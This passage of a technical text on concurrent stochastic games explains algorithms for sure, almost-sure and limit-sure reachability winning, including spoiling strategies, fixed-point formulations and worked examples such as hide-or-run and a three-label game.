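The program removes the first state t from the queue. For each entry that leads to t from a state s with move i, it lowers the counter of (s, i) by one. When a counter reaches zero, every outcome of i at s is winning, which is the condition for s to belong to Pre₁. If s is not already marked as winning, the program marks it, records i as player 1's move there, and adds s to the end of the queue. The program repeats these steps until the queue is empty.

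No state enters the queue twice, so the program lowers a counter at most once for each table entry. Setting up the lists and counters takes one more pass over the table, so the total time is linear in the size of the game. This treats changing a counter as a single operation. On a Turing machine, which works digit by digit, the time grows by a logarithmic factor. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for reachability games the most fundamental result in the book.

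Some games are too large for even one pass over the table. A system with 40 on-off variables, for example, has about a trillion states, too many for a program to list. The program can instead store each set Uₖ as a logical formula over the variables and compute Pre₁ directly on the formulas. The step-by-step version is more useful here than the one with counters, because it handles whole sets at once. MOCHA, a verification tool by Alur and colleagues, works this way.

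### A worked example

The following game has four states, A, B, C and D, and an absorbing target called "goal". Player 1 plays up or down, and player 2 plays left or right.

| State | Player 1's move | Next state if left | Next state if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | goal | goal |
| A | down | D | goal |
| B | up | A | goal |
| B | down | goal | B |
| C | up | B | A or goal, each with probability ½ |
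| C | down | goal | D |
| D | up | goal | D |
| D | down | D | goal |

Each counter starts at the number of outcomes of its move, which is three for "up" at C and two for every other move. The columns show the counters after the program has processed each state in the queue.

| State and move | Start | After goal | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, up | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
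| A, down | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, up | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, down | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, up | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, down | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, up | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, down | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New winning state | goal | A | B | C | none |

Nine entries lead to the goal, so processing it lowers the counters nine times. Only the counter for "up" at A reaches zero, so A joins the winning states with rank 1. Two entries lead to A, one from "up" at B and one from "up" at C. Processing A brings the counter for "up" at B to zero, so B joins with rank 2. Processing B brings the counter for "up" at C to zero, so C joins with rank 3. No entry leads to C, so processing it adds nothing to the queue, and the program stops. The winning states are the goal, A, B and C.

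Player 1's strategy is to play the recorded moves, which are up at A, B and C. The longest possible play from C goes through B and A and reaches the goal in three rounds, which equals the rank of C.

The counter for "down" at B also reaches zero, but only after B has joined the winning states. Although both outcomes of this move are winning states, the play stays at B for ever if player 1 always plays down and player 2 always plays right. Player 1 therefore needs a move that lowers the rank, not just one that keeps the play among the winning states. The program finds such a move by recording the one whose counter reaches zero first.

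At D, each move still has one outcome that leads back to D. This state is left-or-right under another name.

### Player 2's spoiling strategy

The correctness proof gives player 2 a spoiling strategy, which is to choose uniformly at random among all available moves in every state. She can do this without any computation and without knowing which states are winning for player 1. The probabilities need not be equal, as long as every move has a positive probability in every round.

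She may have to randomise because which move hurts player 1 can depend on the move he makes at the same time. In left-or-right, as the previous section explained, for each deterministic strategy of hers, player 1 has one that hits her in the first round. In the hiding state too, each of her deterministic strategies loses for certain to one of his. If she waits in the first round, he can run home at once, and if she throws, he can hide and then walk home.

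In a turn-based deterministic game, player 2 does not need to randomise. From a state outside Sure(R), all of player 1's moves lead to states outside Sure(R), and player 2 has at least one move that does when it is her turn. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that by always choosing such a move, she keeps the play from ever reaching the target.

In concurrent games, a spoiling strategy for sure winning may still let player 1 win with probability 1. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin in the hiding state to decide whether to throw. If player 1 keeps hiding until she throws, he gets home with probability 1. Her strategy is still spoiling, because a play in which she waits forever is possible.

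### As if player 2 saw the move first

A surely winning move has to work against every reply, so it doesn't matter whether player 2 finds the worst reply by luck or because she has seen player 1's move. De Alfaro and colleagues likewise note in the 1998 version of their paper that player 2 can counter a deterministic strategy as if she had seen each move before choosing her own.

Randomising does not help player 1 win surely either. If a randomised strategy wins surely, every move it plays with positive probability must be safe, so he can always play one of those moves instead. This can only remove possible plays, so the resulting deterministic strategy also wins surely.

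The simultaneous game therefore has the same sure winner as a turn-based game in which player 2 moves second. Alur and colleagues construct that game by adding a new vertex for each state s and each move i of player 1. Player 1 chooses one of these vertices at s, and player 2 then chooses the next state from those that can follow s when player 1 plays i. If the original game has random transitions, player 2 can choose the random outcome too, since a sure win must hold for every outcome. The new game is larger than the transition table by at most a constant factor.

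The result is an And-Or graph. At an Or vertex it is enough for one outgoing edge to lead to success, while at an And vertex all of them must. Immerman (1981), in *Number of Quantifiers Is Better Than Number of Tape Cells*, defines reachability in such graphs as the smallest relation with three properties:

- every vertex reaches itself;
- an Or vertex reaches b if at least one of its successors does;
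- an And vertex reaches b if it has successors and all of them do.

In the graph built from a concurrent game, the original states are Or vertices and the added vertices are And vertices. For each And vertex, the linear-time algorithm keeps a counter of the successors not yet known to be winning. When the counter reaches zero, the vertex is winning too.

Immerman showed that And-Or reachability is complete for polynomial time. An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time by marking vertices backwards from the target, and every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it using only logarithmic working memory. He omits the proof details but notes that very similar problems about Boolean circuits were already known to be complete.

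The link with circuits is easy to see when the circuit has only AND and OR gates. Each gate becomes a vertex of the same kind, with edges to the gate's inputs. Each true circuit input leads to the target, and each false one leads only to itself. The circuit's output is then true exactly when its vertex reaches the target. In the game, player 1 tries to show that the output is true by picking a true input at each OR gate, while player 2 looks for a false input at each AND gate.

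Every And-Or graph is itself a turn-based game, so deciding whether a state belongs to Sure(R) is complete for polynomial time too. Finding a path in an ordinary graph, with no opponent, is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, which most researchers believe is a smaller class. An algorithm for Sure(R) that used only logarithmic memory would yield one for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which would be very surprising.

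### Left-or-right is not a sure win

On left-or-right, the algorithm stops immediately and returns only the target, because for each throw player 2 has a move that keeps the game from reaching it. The algorithm therefore classifies the throwing state the same way as the state "wet" in hide-or-run, from which player 1 can never get home.

Yet from the throwing state, player 1 can choose each move by flipping a fair coin and will hit player 2 within 20 rounds with probability greater than 0.999999, and eventually with probability 1.

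## Winning with probability 1

Let Almost(R) be the set of states, such as the throwing state, from which player 1 wins almost surely. De Alfaro and colleagues compute this set by elimination. They discard the states where player 2 can keep the play outside the target, then find the moves player 1 can still make without risk of entering a discarded state.

If player 2 can keep player 1's probability of winning below 1 from some state, then any chance of entering that state also brings player 1's overall probability below 1. To win with probability 1, player 1 therefore has to give up every move that could lead there. With fewer moves, he may no longer be able to escape from parts of the graph he could leave before, so the elimination has to start again.

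De Alfaro and colleagues first published the algorithm in 1998, for games with deterministic transitions, and left the proofs to a technical report. The 2007 version of the paper includes the proofs and covers random transitions too.

### Stay and Safe

Suppose that player 1 may use only some of his moves, and write γ(s) for the moves still open to him at state s. Player 2 keeps all of hers. For a set U of states, let

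Stay₁(U, γ)(s) is the set of moves i in γ(s) such that, for every move j of player 2, every state t with P(t | s, i, j) > 0 lies in U.

These are the open moves that are certain to keep the play in U for one round. The corresponding question for player 2 is where she can be certain of keeping the play in a set V for one round:

Pre₂(V, γ) = { s : player 2 has a move j such that, for every move i in γ(s), every state t with P(t | s, i, j) > 0 lies in V }.

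She chooses j without seeing i, so a single move of hers has to work against all of his open moves.

The Safe operators extend this from one round to the whole play. Safe₂(W, γ) is the largest subset V of W that is contained in Pre₂(V, γ). As long as player 1 uses only moves in γ, player 2 has a move at each state of V that is certain to keep the play in V, so she can keep it there forever. Safe₁(W, γ) is the largest subset V of W such that player 1 has at least one move in Stay₁(V, γ)(s) at every state s of V. Both are greatest fixed points, which can be computed by starting with W and repeatedly removing states that lack a suitable move, until every remaining state has one.

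In left-or-right, Safe₂({throwing}, γ) is empty if player 1 can throw left or right, because player 2 can be hit at either window. If player 1 could only throw left, the set would be {throwing}, because player 2 could always stand at the right window.

### The algorithm

The algorithm keeps a set Uₖ of states that it has not yet eliminated and a record γₖ of the moves still open to player 1.

1. Set U₀ = S, and let γ₀ contain all of player 1's moves.
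2. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, compute
   - Cₖ = Safe₂(Uₖ \ R, γₖ), the states where player 2 can confine the play outside the target;
   - Uₖ₊₁ = Safe₁(Uₖ \ Cₖ, γₖ), the states from which player 1 can be certain of keeping the play away from Cₖ;
   - γₖ₊₁ = Stay₁(Uₖ₊₁, γₖ), the moves that carry no risk of leaving Uₖ₊₁.
3. Stop as soon as Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ, and return Uₖ.

On left-or-right, C₀ is empty, so U₁ = U₀ and the algorithm returns both states. It also removes nothing from the four-state game of the previous section, so player 1 wins almost surely from D as well as from A, B and C.

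Hide-or-run takes three rounds:

| Round k | Uₖ | Moves open at "hiding" | Cₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hiding, safe, home, wet | hide, run | wet |
| 1 | hiding, safe, home | hide | hiding |
| 2 | safe, home | – | none |

In round 0, the computation of C₀ starts with the three states outside the target. The safe state is removed from this set first, because it leads home. The hiding state is removed next, because player 1 may run home if player 2 waits and may reach the safe state if she throws. This leaves only the wet state in C₀. Player 1 can avoid it by hiding, so the hiding state remains in the game after this round, but he can no longer run, because running might get him wet.

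In round 1, player 1's only available move is to hide, and player 2 can respond by waiting forever. The hiding state therefore forms C₁, and the algorithm removes it. In round 2, player 2 cannot confine the play anywhere, so the algorithm returns {safe, home}.

Neither snowball game shows what Safe₁ adds to the removal of Cₖ, so suppose we add a state called "gate", from which the play goes home or to the hiding state with probability ½ each. Player 2 can never confine the play at the gate, because it may go home at once, so the gate belongs to no Cₖ. But when round 1 removes the hiding state, player 1 cannot ensure that the play from the gate avoids that state, so Safe₁ removes the gate too.

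### Player 1 wins from the states that remain

Let U be the set the algorithm returns, and let γ be the moves still open at the end. Every state in U has at least one open move, and the open moves never lead out of U. Safe₂(U \ R, γ) is empty, since otherwise the algorithm would have continued. Player 1 wins by choosing uniformly at random among the open moves of the current state.

We can see why this works by ranking each state by the step at which it drops out while the algorithm computes that last, empty set. Target states have rank 0. A state of rank r drops out because player 2 has no move that is certain to keep the play among the states of rank r or higher. So for each of her moves, player 1 has an open move that may lead to a state of lower rank. Since he plays all his open moves with positive probability, the rank falls with positive probability whatever she does.

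Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the game, divided by the largest number of moves open to player 1 in any state. In every round, the rank falls with probability at least p. This holds even if player 2 randomises, because the probability is then an average of values that are all at least p. If U has n states outside the target, no rank exceeds n, so play from any state in U reaches the target within n rounds with probability at least pⁿ.

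If the play has not reached the target after n rounds, it is still in U, and it again has probability at least pⁿ of reaching the target in the next n rounds. The probability that it has not reached the target after kn rounds is therefore at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ. This tends to 0 as k grows, so player 1 wins with probability 1. Adding up these bounds shows that the expected number of rounds is at most n/pⁿ. For left-or-right, n = 1 and p = ½, so the bound is 2 rounds, which is the exact expected number.

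A non-uniform distribution also wins if it is fixed and gives every open move a positive probability, though the expected time may be longer. For example, a biased coin wins in left-or-right.

A finite expected time can still be very long. Suppose player 1 has to hit player 2 twenty times in a row, and every miss sends him back to the start. If either player chooses his move by tossing a fair coin in each round, a throw hits with probability ½ whatever the other does, and the expected time is 2²¹ − 2 rounds, or about two million. Since player 2 can do this, no strategy of player 1 guarantees a shorter expected time. The algorithm still identifies all 20 states as winning in its first round.

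From a state outside Almost(R), player 1 cannot guarantee a finite expected time to reach the target, because player 2 can leave a positive probability that the play never reaches it. Almost(R) is therefore also the set of states from which player 1 can guarantee a finite expected time. The hiding state has value 1 but is not in this set.

### A spoiling strategy for hide-or-run

We still need to show that the algorithm removes only states from which player 2 can prevent an almost-sure win. In the hiding state, she needs a positive chance of throwing in every round and a positive chance of never throwing. She can have both if her probability of throwing is positive in every round but shrinks fast enough for the sum over all rounds to stay below 1.

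For example, she can throw in round k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ (¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on) if she still has her snowball. These numbers add up to ½, so the probability that she ever throws is at most ½.

- If he never runs while she is waiting, then with probability at least ½ she never throws, and he stays behind the hill for ever.
- Otherwise, there is a first round n in which he runs with some probability r > 0 if she has not yet thrown. The play reaches this round with probability at least ½. She then throws with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so she hits him with probability at least r/2ⁿ⁺².

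Either way, the probability that he gets home is below 1, though it can be very close to 1. If he hides for nine rounds and runs in the tenth, he gets wet only if she throws in that round, which has probability less than 1/2048. In general, no strategy of hers can do much better, because the value of the hiding state is 1.

### Spoiling strategies in general

The same idea works in every game. De Alfaro and colleagues choose numbers q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, all between 0 and 1, whose infinite product is ½. One such sequence is

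qⱼ = 2^(−1/2^(j+1)),

which starts with about 0.71, 0.84 and 0.92. If the play is in Cₖ after j rounds, player 2 does the following:

- with probability qⱼ, she chooses uniformly among the moves that are certain to keep the play in Cₖ as long as player 1 uses only moves in γₖ;
- with probability 1 − qⱼ, she chooses uniformly among all her moves.

In states that belong to no Cₖ, she always chooses uniformly among all her moves.

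The proof is by induction on k, following the order in which the algorithm removes states. Assume that the strategy keeps player 1's probability of winning below 1 from every state outside Uₖ, regardless of the round in which play reaches it. For k = 0 there are no such states, so the assumption holds trivially.

Suppose first that the play starts in Cₖ. If player 1 uses only moves in γₖ while the play is in Cₖ, then with probability at least ½ player 2 draws a confining move in every round, and the play never leaves Cₖ. Now suppose player 1 has a positive probability of using some other move while the play is in Cₖ. The algorithm closed that move because at least one reply may take the play out of Uₖ. Player 2 gives every reply a positive probability, so the play leaves Uₖ with positive probability, and from there player 1 reaches the target with probability less than 1.

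The remaining case is a state, such as the gate, that is outside Cₖ but that the algorithm removes in round k. From such a state, player 1 cannot be certain of keeping the play in Uₖ and away from Cₖ. If player 2 chooses uniformly among all her moves, the play enters Cₖ or leaves Uₖ with positive probability, and the previous cases apply.

The algorithm is therefore correct. The proof also establishes determinacy for almost-sure winning, since it gives player 1 a winning strategy from each state in the final set and player 2 a spoiling strategy from every other state.

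### Why player 2 has to count the rounds

Player 1's winning strategy is memoryless, but player 2's spoiling strategy depends on the round number, and in hide-or-run she needs infinite memory. If she throws with the same positive probability in every round, however small, player 1 wins with probability 1 by hiding until she throws, as he did when she tossed a fair coin.

Any finite-memory strategy for player 2 fails for a similar reason. Such a strategy stores one of finitely many memory states, updates it after each round and uses it to choose the next distribution. While the play stays at "hiding", every update receives the same input, so the memory states eventually repeat in a cycle. Player 1 can keep track of player 2's memory state by making the same updates. He hides whenever her strategy gives throwing a positive probability and runs whenever it gives throwing probability 0, so she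 can never hit him.

If the cycle contains a round in which she is certain to wait, he runs home in that round at the latest. Otherwise, her probability of throwing is positive in every round of the cycle. The cycle is finite, so these probabilities have a positive minimum, and with probability 1 she eventually throws while he hides. He gets home with probability 1 in both cases. This argument does not apply to the counting strategy, because its probabilities of throwing are all positive but have no positive minimum.

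*Concurrent Omega-Regular Games* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2000) states that if player 2 has a finite-memory spoiling strategy for almost-sure winning, then almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide. So in any game with a state that is limit-sure but not almost-sure for player 1, every spoiling strategy needs infinite memory.

In turn-based games, player 2 has a deterministic, memoryless spoiling strategy. Within a set Cₖ, she has to combine confinement with a threat only in states where both players have a choice, and turn-based games have no such states. If only she has a choice, player 1 has no closed move to use, so she can play a confining move. If only he has a choice, her single move both confines the play and punishes him for using a closed move.

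Against that strategy, player 1 faces a Markov decision process, in which some strategy achieves the maximum probability of reaching the target. From every state outside Almost(R), this maximum is below 1, so the state's value is too. Almost-sure and limit-sure winning are therefore the same in turn-based games, even with random transitions.

### Quadratic time

The Safe operators take linear time to compute, using counters much like those for sure winning. For Safe₂, each state's counter holds the number of player 2's moves that may still confine the play, and the algorithm removes the state when its counter reaches zero. Safe₁ works the same way with the players exchanged.

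Every round of the algorithm except the last removes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. Each round takes time linear in the size of the game, so the total time is quadratic. The game with 1,000 states and 100,000 table entries takes at most 1,000 rounds and a few hundred million steps.

Some games need that many rounds. One example is a row of hills with hide-or-run played at each. If player 2 hits player 1 at hill 1, player 1 ends up wet. A hit at any later hill only sends player 1 back to the previous hill, where player 2 has a new snowball. The algorithm first removes "wet", which makes running at hill 1 too risky, so it removes hill 1 next. Running at hill 2 becomes too risky only after that, and so on. The algorithm removes one hill per round and goes through all the remaining hills each time, so its running time grows with the square of the number of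 hills.

Faster methods exist when only one player has choices. De Alfaro and colleagues mention a linear-time algorithm for games where only player 2 has choices, and a subquadratic one for games where only player 1 does.

### Only the possible successors matter

The algorithm uses each transition probability P(t | s, i, j) only to check whether it is positive, so the exact values do not affect who wins.

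Player 1 does not need to know the transition probabilities to play well. His uniform strategy depends only on which moves are open, and player 2's spoiling strategy depends only on the sets that the algorithm computes. The same two strategies therefore work in every game with the same possible transitions. The probabilities do affect how long player 1 has to wait, since p appears in the bound n/pⁿ, and how likely he is to reach the target from the states outside Almost(R).

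### A fixed point inside a fixed point

De Alfaro and Henzinger write the algorithm as a single formula. They use an operator with two arguments. For sets Y ⊆ X, a state belongs to Apre₁(X, Y) if player 1 has a distribution over his moves such that, whatever player 2 does, the next state lies in X with probability 1 and in Y with positive probability. The set of almost-sure winning states is then

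Almost(R) = νX. μY. (Apre₁(X, Y) ∪ R).

The symbol μ stands for a least fixed point and ν for a greatest one. The inner computation keeps X fixed and grows Y from the empty set. It first adds the target, then the states from which player 1 can make progress towards the target without risking an exit from X. When Y stops growing, it becomes the new X, and the inner computation restarts with this smaller set.

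For hide-or-run, X begins as the set of all states. In the first run, Y gains "home", then "safe", then "hiding", but never "wet". In the second run, X no longer contains "wet", so running is not allowed, and Y gains only "home" and "safe". A third run gives the same set.

The greatest fixed point ensures that player 1 can stay in X forever, and the least fixed point ensures that he has a positive probability of reaching the target from every state in X. Sure winning required only the least fixed point.

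With a small change, the formula also covers games that have no absorbing target and in which player 1 wants to visit R infinitely often. De Alfaro and Henzinger show that the almost-sure version of this harder goal can also be solved in quadratic time, and *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) notes that a uniform memoryless strategy again suffices for player 1. Other goals need formulas with more nesting. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) uses three levels, νX. μY. νZ, for games with rewards of 0 or 1 in which player 1 wants a long-run average of 1.

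### A turn-based game with a repeated goal

A least fixed point inside a greatest one also describes the winner of a Büchi game, a turn-based game without chance in which player 1 wants to visit certain marked vertices infinitely often. In *Trading Probability for Fairness*, Jurdziński, Kupferman and Henzinger (2002) connect the two kinds of game by turning every concurrent game into a Büchi game in which player 1 wins surely from exactly the states in Almost(R).

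The difficulty is that in a turn-based game, whoever moves later sees what the other has done. The construction gives this advantage to player 1 and then limits it. At each state s outside the target, a round goes as follows:

1. Player 2 announces a move j.
2. Player 1, who knows j, announces a move i.
3. Player 2 either accepts or challenges.
4. If she accepts, player 1 chooses the next state from those that can follow s under i and j.
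5. If she challenges, she picks any move j′ in place of j and then chooses the next state from those that can follow s under i and j′.

The marked vertices are the target states and the vertices that the play passes through after a challenge.

Player 2 accepts to test whether player 1 can make progress against j, and challenges to test whether his reply i would have been safe against all her other moves. Each challenge counts as a visit to a marked vertex, so she cannot win by challenging for ever. She has to use a challenge to reach a state from which she can win.

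In left-or-right, player 1 names the throw that hits the window player 2 has announced. If she accepts, he hits her and wins. If she keeps challenging and moving to the other window, the play passes through marked vertices infinitely often, so he also wins. His strategy doesn't use randomization.

In the hiding state, player 2 announces that she will wait. If player 1 names "run", she challenges, switches to throwing, and gets him wet. If he names "hide", she accepts, and the play returns to the hiding state without visiting a marked vertex. She can repeat this forever, so she wins.

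The Büchi game is only a constant factor larger than the original game if the challenge vertices do not record the announced move j, which no longer matters at that point. Programs that solve Büchi games can therefore also solve concurrent games. Jurdziński and colleagues caution that the Büchi game is a tool for computing the winner and no longer a natural model of the original system.

Translating a Büchi game into a reachability game is easier. We add a new target state, and at each visit to a marked vertex the play moves there with probability ½. If player 1 can force infinitely many visits, he reaches the new state with probability 1. The two problems therefore have the same complexity up to a constant factor. In 2002, it was not known whether they could be solved in linear time.

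*Turn-Based Qualitative Solution of Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) later took a turn-based approach to winning with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Games with infinitely many states

The proof relied on the graph being finite, because it took p to be the smallest positive probability and n to be the number of states. On an infinite graph, the exact probabilities can matter. Suppose a token starts at 1 on the number line and, in each round, moves one step down with probability q and one step up otherwise. It reaches 0 with probability 1 if q is at least ½, but not if q is smaller, although the possible moves are the same. Versions of the algorithm still work for two kinds of infinite games.

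*Reachability for Branching Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Etessami, Martinov and colleagues, 2018) studies populations (of cells, for example) whose members belong to finitely many types. For each member, the two players simultaneously choose moves that determine the probabilities of its possible offspring. One player wants a member of a target type to appear eventually. There are infinitely many possible populations, but an algorithm that builds on the one for finite games decides in polynomial time whether that player can win with probability 1.

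The winning strategies are more complicated than on a finite graph, where a memoryless strategy is always enough. A player may have to treat members of the same type differently, depending on the history. The result also depends on the goal. Etessami and colleagues point out that a similar algorithm for deciding whether the population dies out would resolve two major open problems.

*Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (Stan, Najib and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that communicate through a queue of unlimited length, which loses each message with a fixed probability in every round. A state records the agents' situation and the whole content of the queue. There are infinitely many states, so the algorithm represents infinite sets of them by finite automata and applies Stay and Safe to the automata.

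The algorithm relies on two facts about queues. First, in every infinite sequence of queue contents, some entry can be obtained from a later one by deleting messages, so the algorithm always stops. Second, a longer queue tends to lose more messages, so with probability 1 the play returns infinitely often to the finite set of states with an empty queue. As in finite games, the exact loss rate does not affect who wins, and player 2 may still have to count the rounds.

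## Winning with probability as close to 1 as desired

Let Limit(R) be the set of states from which player 1 wins limit-surely. The hiding state is in this set, although the almost-sure algorithm removes it because player 1 cannot be sure of getting home without risking a hit. A player who only needs to win with probability 0.99 can accept a risk that is small compared with his chance of getting away.

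Suppose he runs with probability ε = 0.01 in every round.

- If player 2 throws at once, she hits him with probability 0.01. Otherwise he was hiding, and he walks home. He wins with probability 0.99.
- If she always waits, he gets home with probability 1, after 100 rounds on average.

A later throw is even less likely to hit him, so he guarantees exactly 0.99. With ε = 0.001 he guarantees 0.999, but if she always waits, he needs 1,000 rounds on average.

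The value equation for hide-or-run already showed that the game's value is 1. De Alfaro and colleagues found a quadratic-time algorithm that identifies all states of value 1 without solving any equations.

### Limit escape

Let U be the set of states that the algorithm has not yet eliminated, and let C be a subset of U that contains no target states and in which player 2 may be able to keep the play. At a state s in C, player 1 wants the play to leave C but stay in U. Suppose player 1 draws his move from a distribution x and player 2 draws hers from a distribution y. Let leave(x, y) be the probability that the next state is outside C, and let capture(x, y) be the probability that it is outside U. Because C is a subset of U, leaving U also means leaving C.

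The state s is *limit-escape* with respect to C and U if

sup over x of inf over y of leave(x, y) / capture(x, y) = ∞.

The ratio counts as infinite if only capture(x, y) is zero, and as 0 if both probabilities are zero. The condition means that for every number N, player 1 has a distribution that makes leaving C at least N times as likely as capture, whatever player 2 does. If C contains only s and player 1 uses this distribution in every round, the play eventually leaves C, and the probability that it leaves by capture is at most 1/N.

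For hide-or-run, take C = {hiding} and U = {hiding, safe, home}. If player 1 runs with probability ε and player 2 throws with probability y, then

leave = y + ε(1 − y) and capture = εy.

The ratio is smallest at y = 1, where it equals 1/ε. He can make this as large as he likes, so the hiding state is limit-escape.

The almost-sure algorithm uses a stricter condition, which de Alfaro and colleagues call safe escape. There must be a distribution x such that, for every y, capture(x, y) is zero and leave(x, y) is positive. The hiding state does not meet this condition because hiding is the only move without risk, and hiding does not leave C if player 2 waits.

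### Labelling the moves

We can test for limit escape by looking only at which transitions are possible. Draw a graph with player 1's moves at s on one side and player 2's on the other. For each move a of player 1 and each move b of player 2, add

- an edge from a to b if the two moves together can lead out of C;
- an edge from b to a if they can lead out of U.

Then assign labels in rounds i = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

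1. Give label i to every unlabelled move of player 1 whose incoming edges all come from moves that already have labels.
2. Give label i to every unlabelled move of player 2 that has an incoming edge from a labelled move.

Stop when a round adds no labels. The state is limit-escape exactly when all of player 2's moves have labels.

A move of player 1 gets label 0 if it carries no risk, and a move of player 2 gets label 0 if a riskless move of player 1 may take the play out of C against it. In hide-or-run, hiding gets label 0, and so does throwing, because the play reaches the safe state if player 2 throws while player 1 hides. Running is risky only against throwing, which now has a label, so running gets label 1. Waiting also gets label 1, because player 1 gets home if he runs while player 2 waits.

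If all of her moves have labels, all of his do too. For a small ε > 0, he plays each move with label i > 0 with probability εⁱ and divides the remaining probability equally among the moves with label 0. In hide-or-run, this means running with probability ε.

*The Value 1 Problem Under Finite-memory Strategies for Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) expresses the labelling as a single least fixed point over both players' moves. A player 1 move joins the set if it carries no risk against the player 2 moves still outside the set. A player 2 move joins if some player 1 move in the set may defeat it. The order in which the moves join gives the labels.

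### A state with three labels

In the following game, each player has three moves in the state s, and both "target" and "lost" are absorbing.

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | target | s | s |
| a₁ | lost | target | s |
| a₂ | lost | lost | target |

Player 1 reaches the target if his move has the same number as player 2's. He loses if his number is higher, and they play another round if it is lower.

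Take C = {s} and U = {s, target}. The move a₀ carries no risk, so it gets label 0, and b₀ gets label 0 because a₀ defeats it. The move a₁ is risky only against b₀, so a₁ gets label 1, and so does b₁. The move a₂ is risky only against b₀ and b₁, so a₂ gets label 2, and so does b₂. All of player 2's moves have labels, so s is limit-escape.

With ε = 0.01, player 1 plays a₁ with probability 0.01, a₂ with probability 0.0001 and a₀ with the remaining 0.9899. His strategy is memoryless, so player 2 faces a Markov decision process and has a best reply that repeats a single move. There are only three cases to check:

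| Player 2 always plays | Target, per round | Lost, per round | Another round | Player 1 wins with probability | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0.9899 | 0.0101 | 0 | 0.9899 | 1 |
| b₁ | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.01/0.0101 ≈ 0.9901 | about 99 |
| b₂ | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 | 1 | 10,000 |

He therefore guarantees 0.9899. For general ε the guarantee is 1 − ε − ε², which tends to 1.

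Player 1 must play the two risky moves, a₁ and a₂, with probabilities of different orders of magnitude. If he played each with probability 0.01, player 2 could always play b₁. Player 1 would then be as likely to lose as to reach the target in each round, and he would win with probability only ½.

He does not win almost surely from s. His only move without risk is a₀, and if he always plays it, she can play b₁ forever. If he plays a₁ or a₂ with positive probability in some round, she can play b₀ in the first such round.

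### Why the labels give the right answer

Let M be the largest number of moves that either player has in any state, and let δ be the smallest positive transition probability. Assume that ε is at most 1/(2M), so that each of player 1's moves with label 0 has probability at least 1/(2M).

Suppose first that every move of player 2 has a label, and that she plays a move b with label i.

- Some move a of player 1 with the same label has an edge to b. He plays a with probability at least εⁱ/(2M), and a and b together lead out of C with probability at least δ. The probability of leaving C is therefore at least δεⁱ/(2M).
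- Any move of player 1 that risks capture against b has an edge from b, so it can only get a label after b does. Its label is at least i + 1, and the total probability of all such moves is at most Mεⁱ⁺¹.

The probability of leaving is therefore at least δ/(2M²ε) times the probability of capture, and this factor grows without bound as ε shrinks. The same bound holds if she randomises, because both probabilities are then averages over her moves.

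Now suppose that some of player 2's moves have no label. She can choose uniformly at random among these unlabelled moves.

- If player 1 plays a labelled move, the play stays in C, because otherwise her move would have a label.
- If he plays an unlabelled move, at least one of her unlabelled moves can lead to capture, because otherwise his move would have a label. She plays that move with probability at least 1/M, so the probability of capture is at least δ/M.

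Let z be the total probability he gives to unlabelled moves. The play leaves C with probability at most z, and capture has probability at least zδ/M. The ratio of the probability of leaving C to the probability of capture is therefore at most M/δ, so the state is not limit-escape.

### When the labels run out

In one-round left-or-right, player 1 has only one throw, and a miss ends the game in an absorbing state called "missed". With C = {throwing} and U = {throwing, hit}, each throw risks a miss, because player 2 may be standing at the other window. No move gets label 0, so the labelling stops immediately. This agrees with the value of ½ from the matrix game. If player 2 tosses a fair coin, the play always leaves C, and half the time it leaves by capture, so the ratio is 2, which equals the bound M/δ.

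The labelling can also stop before every move has a label. In a variant of the 3×3 game, a₂ against b₂ reaches the target with probability ½ and loses otherwise. The first four labels stay the same, but a₂ can now get a label only after b₂ has one, and b₂ only after a₂, so neither gets one. Player 2 can play b₂, her only unlabelled move, in every round. The game then stays at s while player 1 plays a₀ or a₁, and when he plays a₂, he wins with probability ½. The change lowers the value of s from 1 to ½.

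### The algorithm

For sets W and U with W contained in U, let LimSafe(W, U) be the largest subset V of W in which no state is limit-escape with respect to V and U. We can compute it by starting with V = W and removing limit-escape states until none are left. A limit-escape state remains limit-escape as V shrinks, because a smaller set is easier to leave, so the order of removal does not affect the result.

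The algorithm uses the nested removal scheme of the previous section, with limit escape in place of safe escape:

1. Set U₀ = S.
2. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, compute
   - Cₖ = LimSafe(Uₖ \ R, Uₖ);
   - Uₖ₊₁ = Safe₁(Uₖ \ Cₖ, Γ₁), where Γ₁ contains all of player 1's moves.
3. Stop as soon as Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ, and return Uₖ.

On hide-or-run, it runs as follows:

| Round k | Uₖ | Removed as limit-escape, in order | Cₖ |
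|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hiding, safe, home, wet | safe, hiding | wet |
| 1 | hiding, safe, home | safe, hiding | none |

In round 0, no state lies outside U₀, so no move is risky and limit escape is the same as safe escape. Player 1 cannot escape only from the wet state. In round 1, running is risky, but the algorithm still labels the hiding state limit-escape. C₁ is empty, so the algorithm returns all states except "wet".

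In one-round left-or-right, C₀ contains only the missed state. Safe₁ then removes the throwing state, because neither throw is certain to avoid a miss. In the row of hills from the previous section, the almost-sure algorithm removes every hill in turn, while the limit-sure algorithm removes only "wet".

### Player 1 wins from the states that remain

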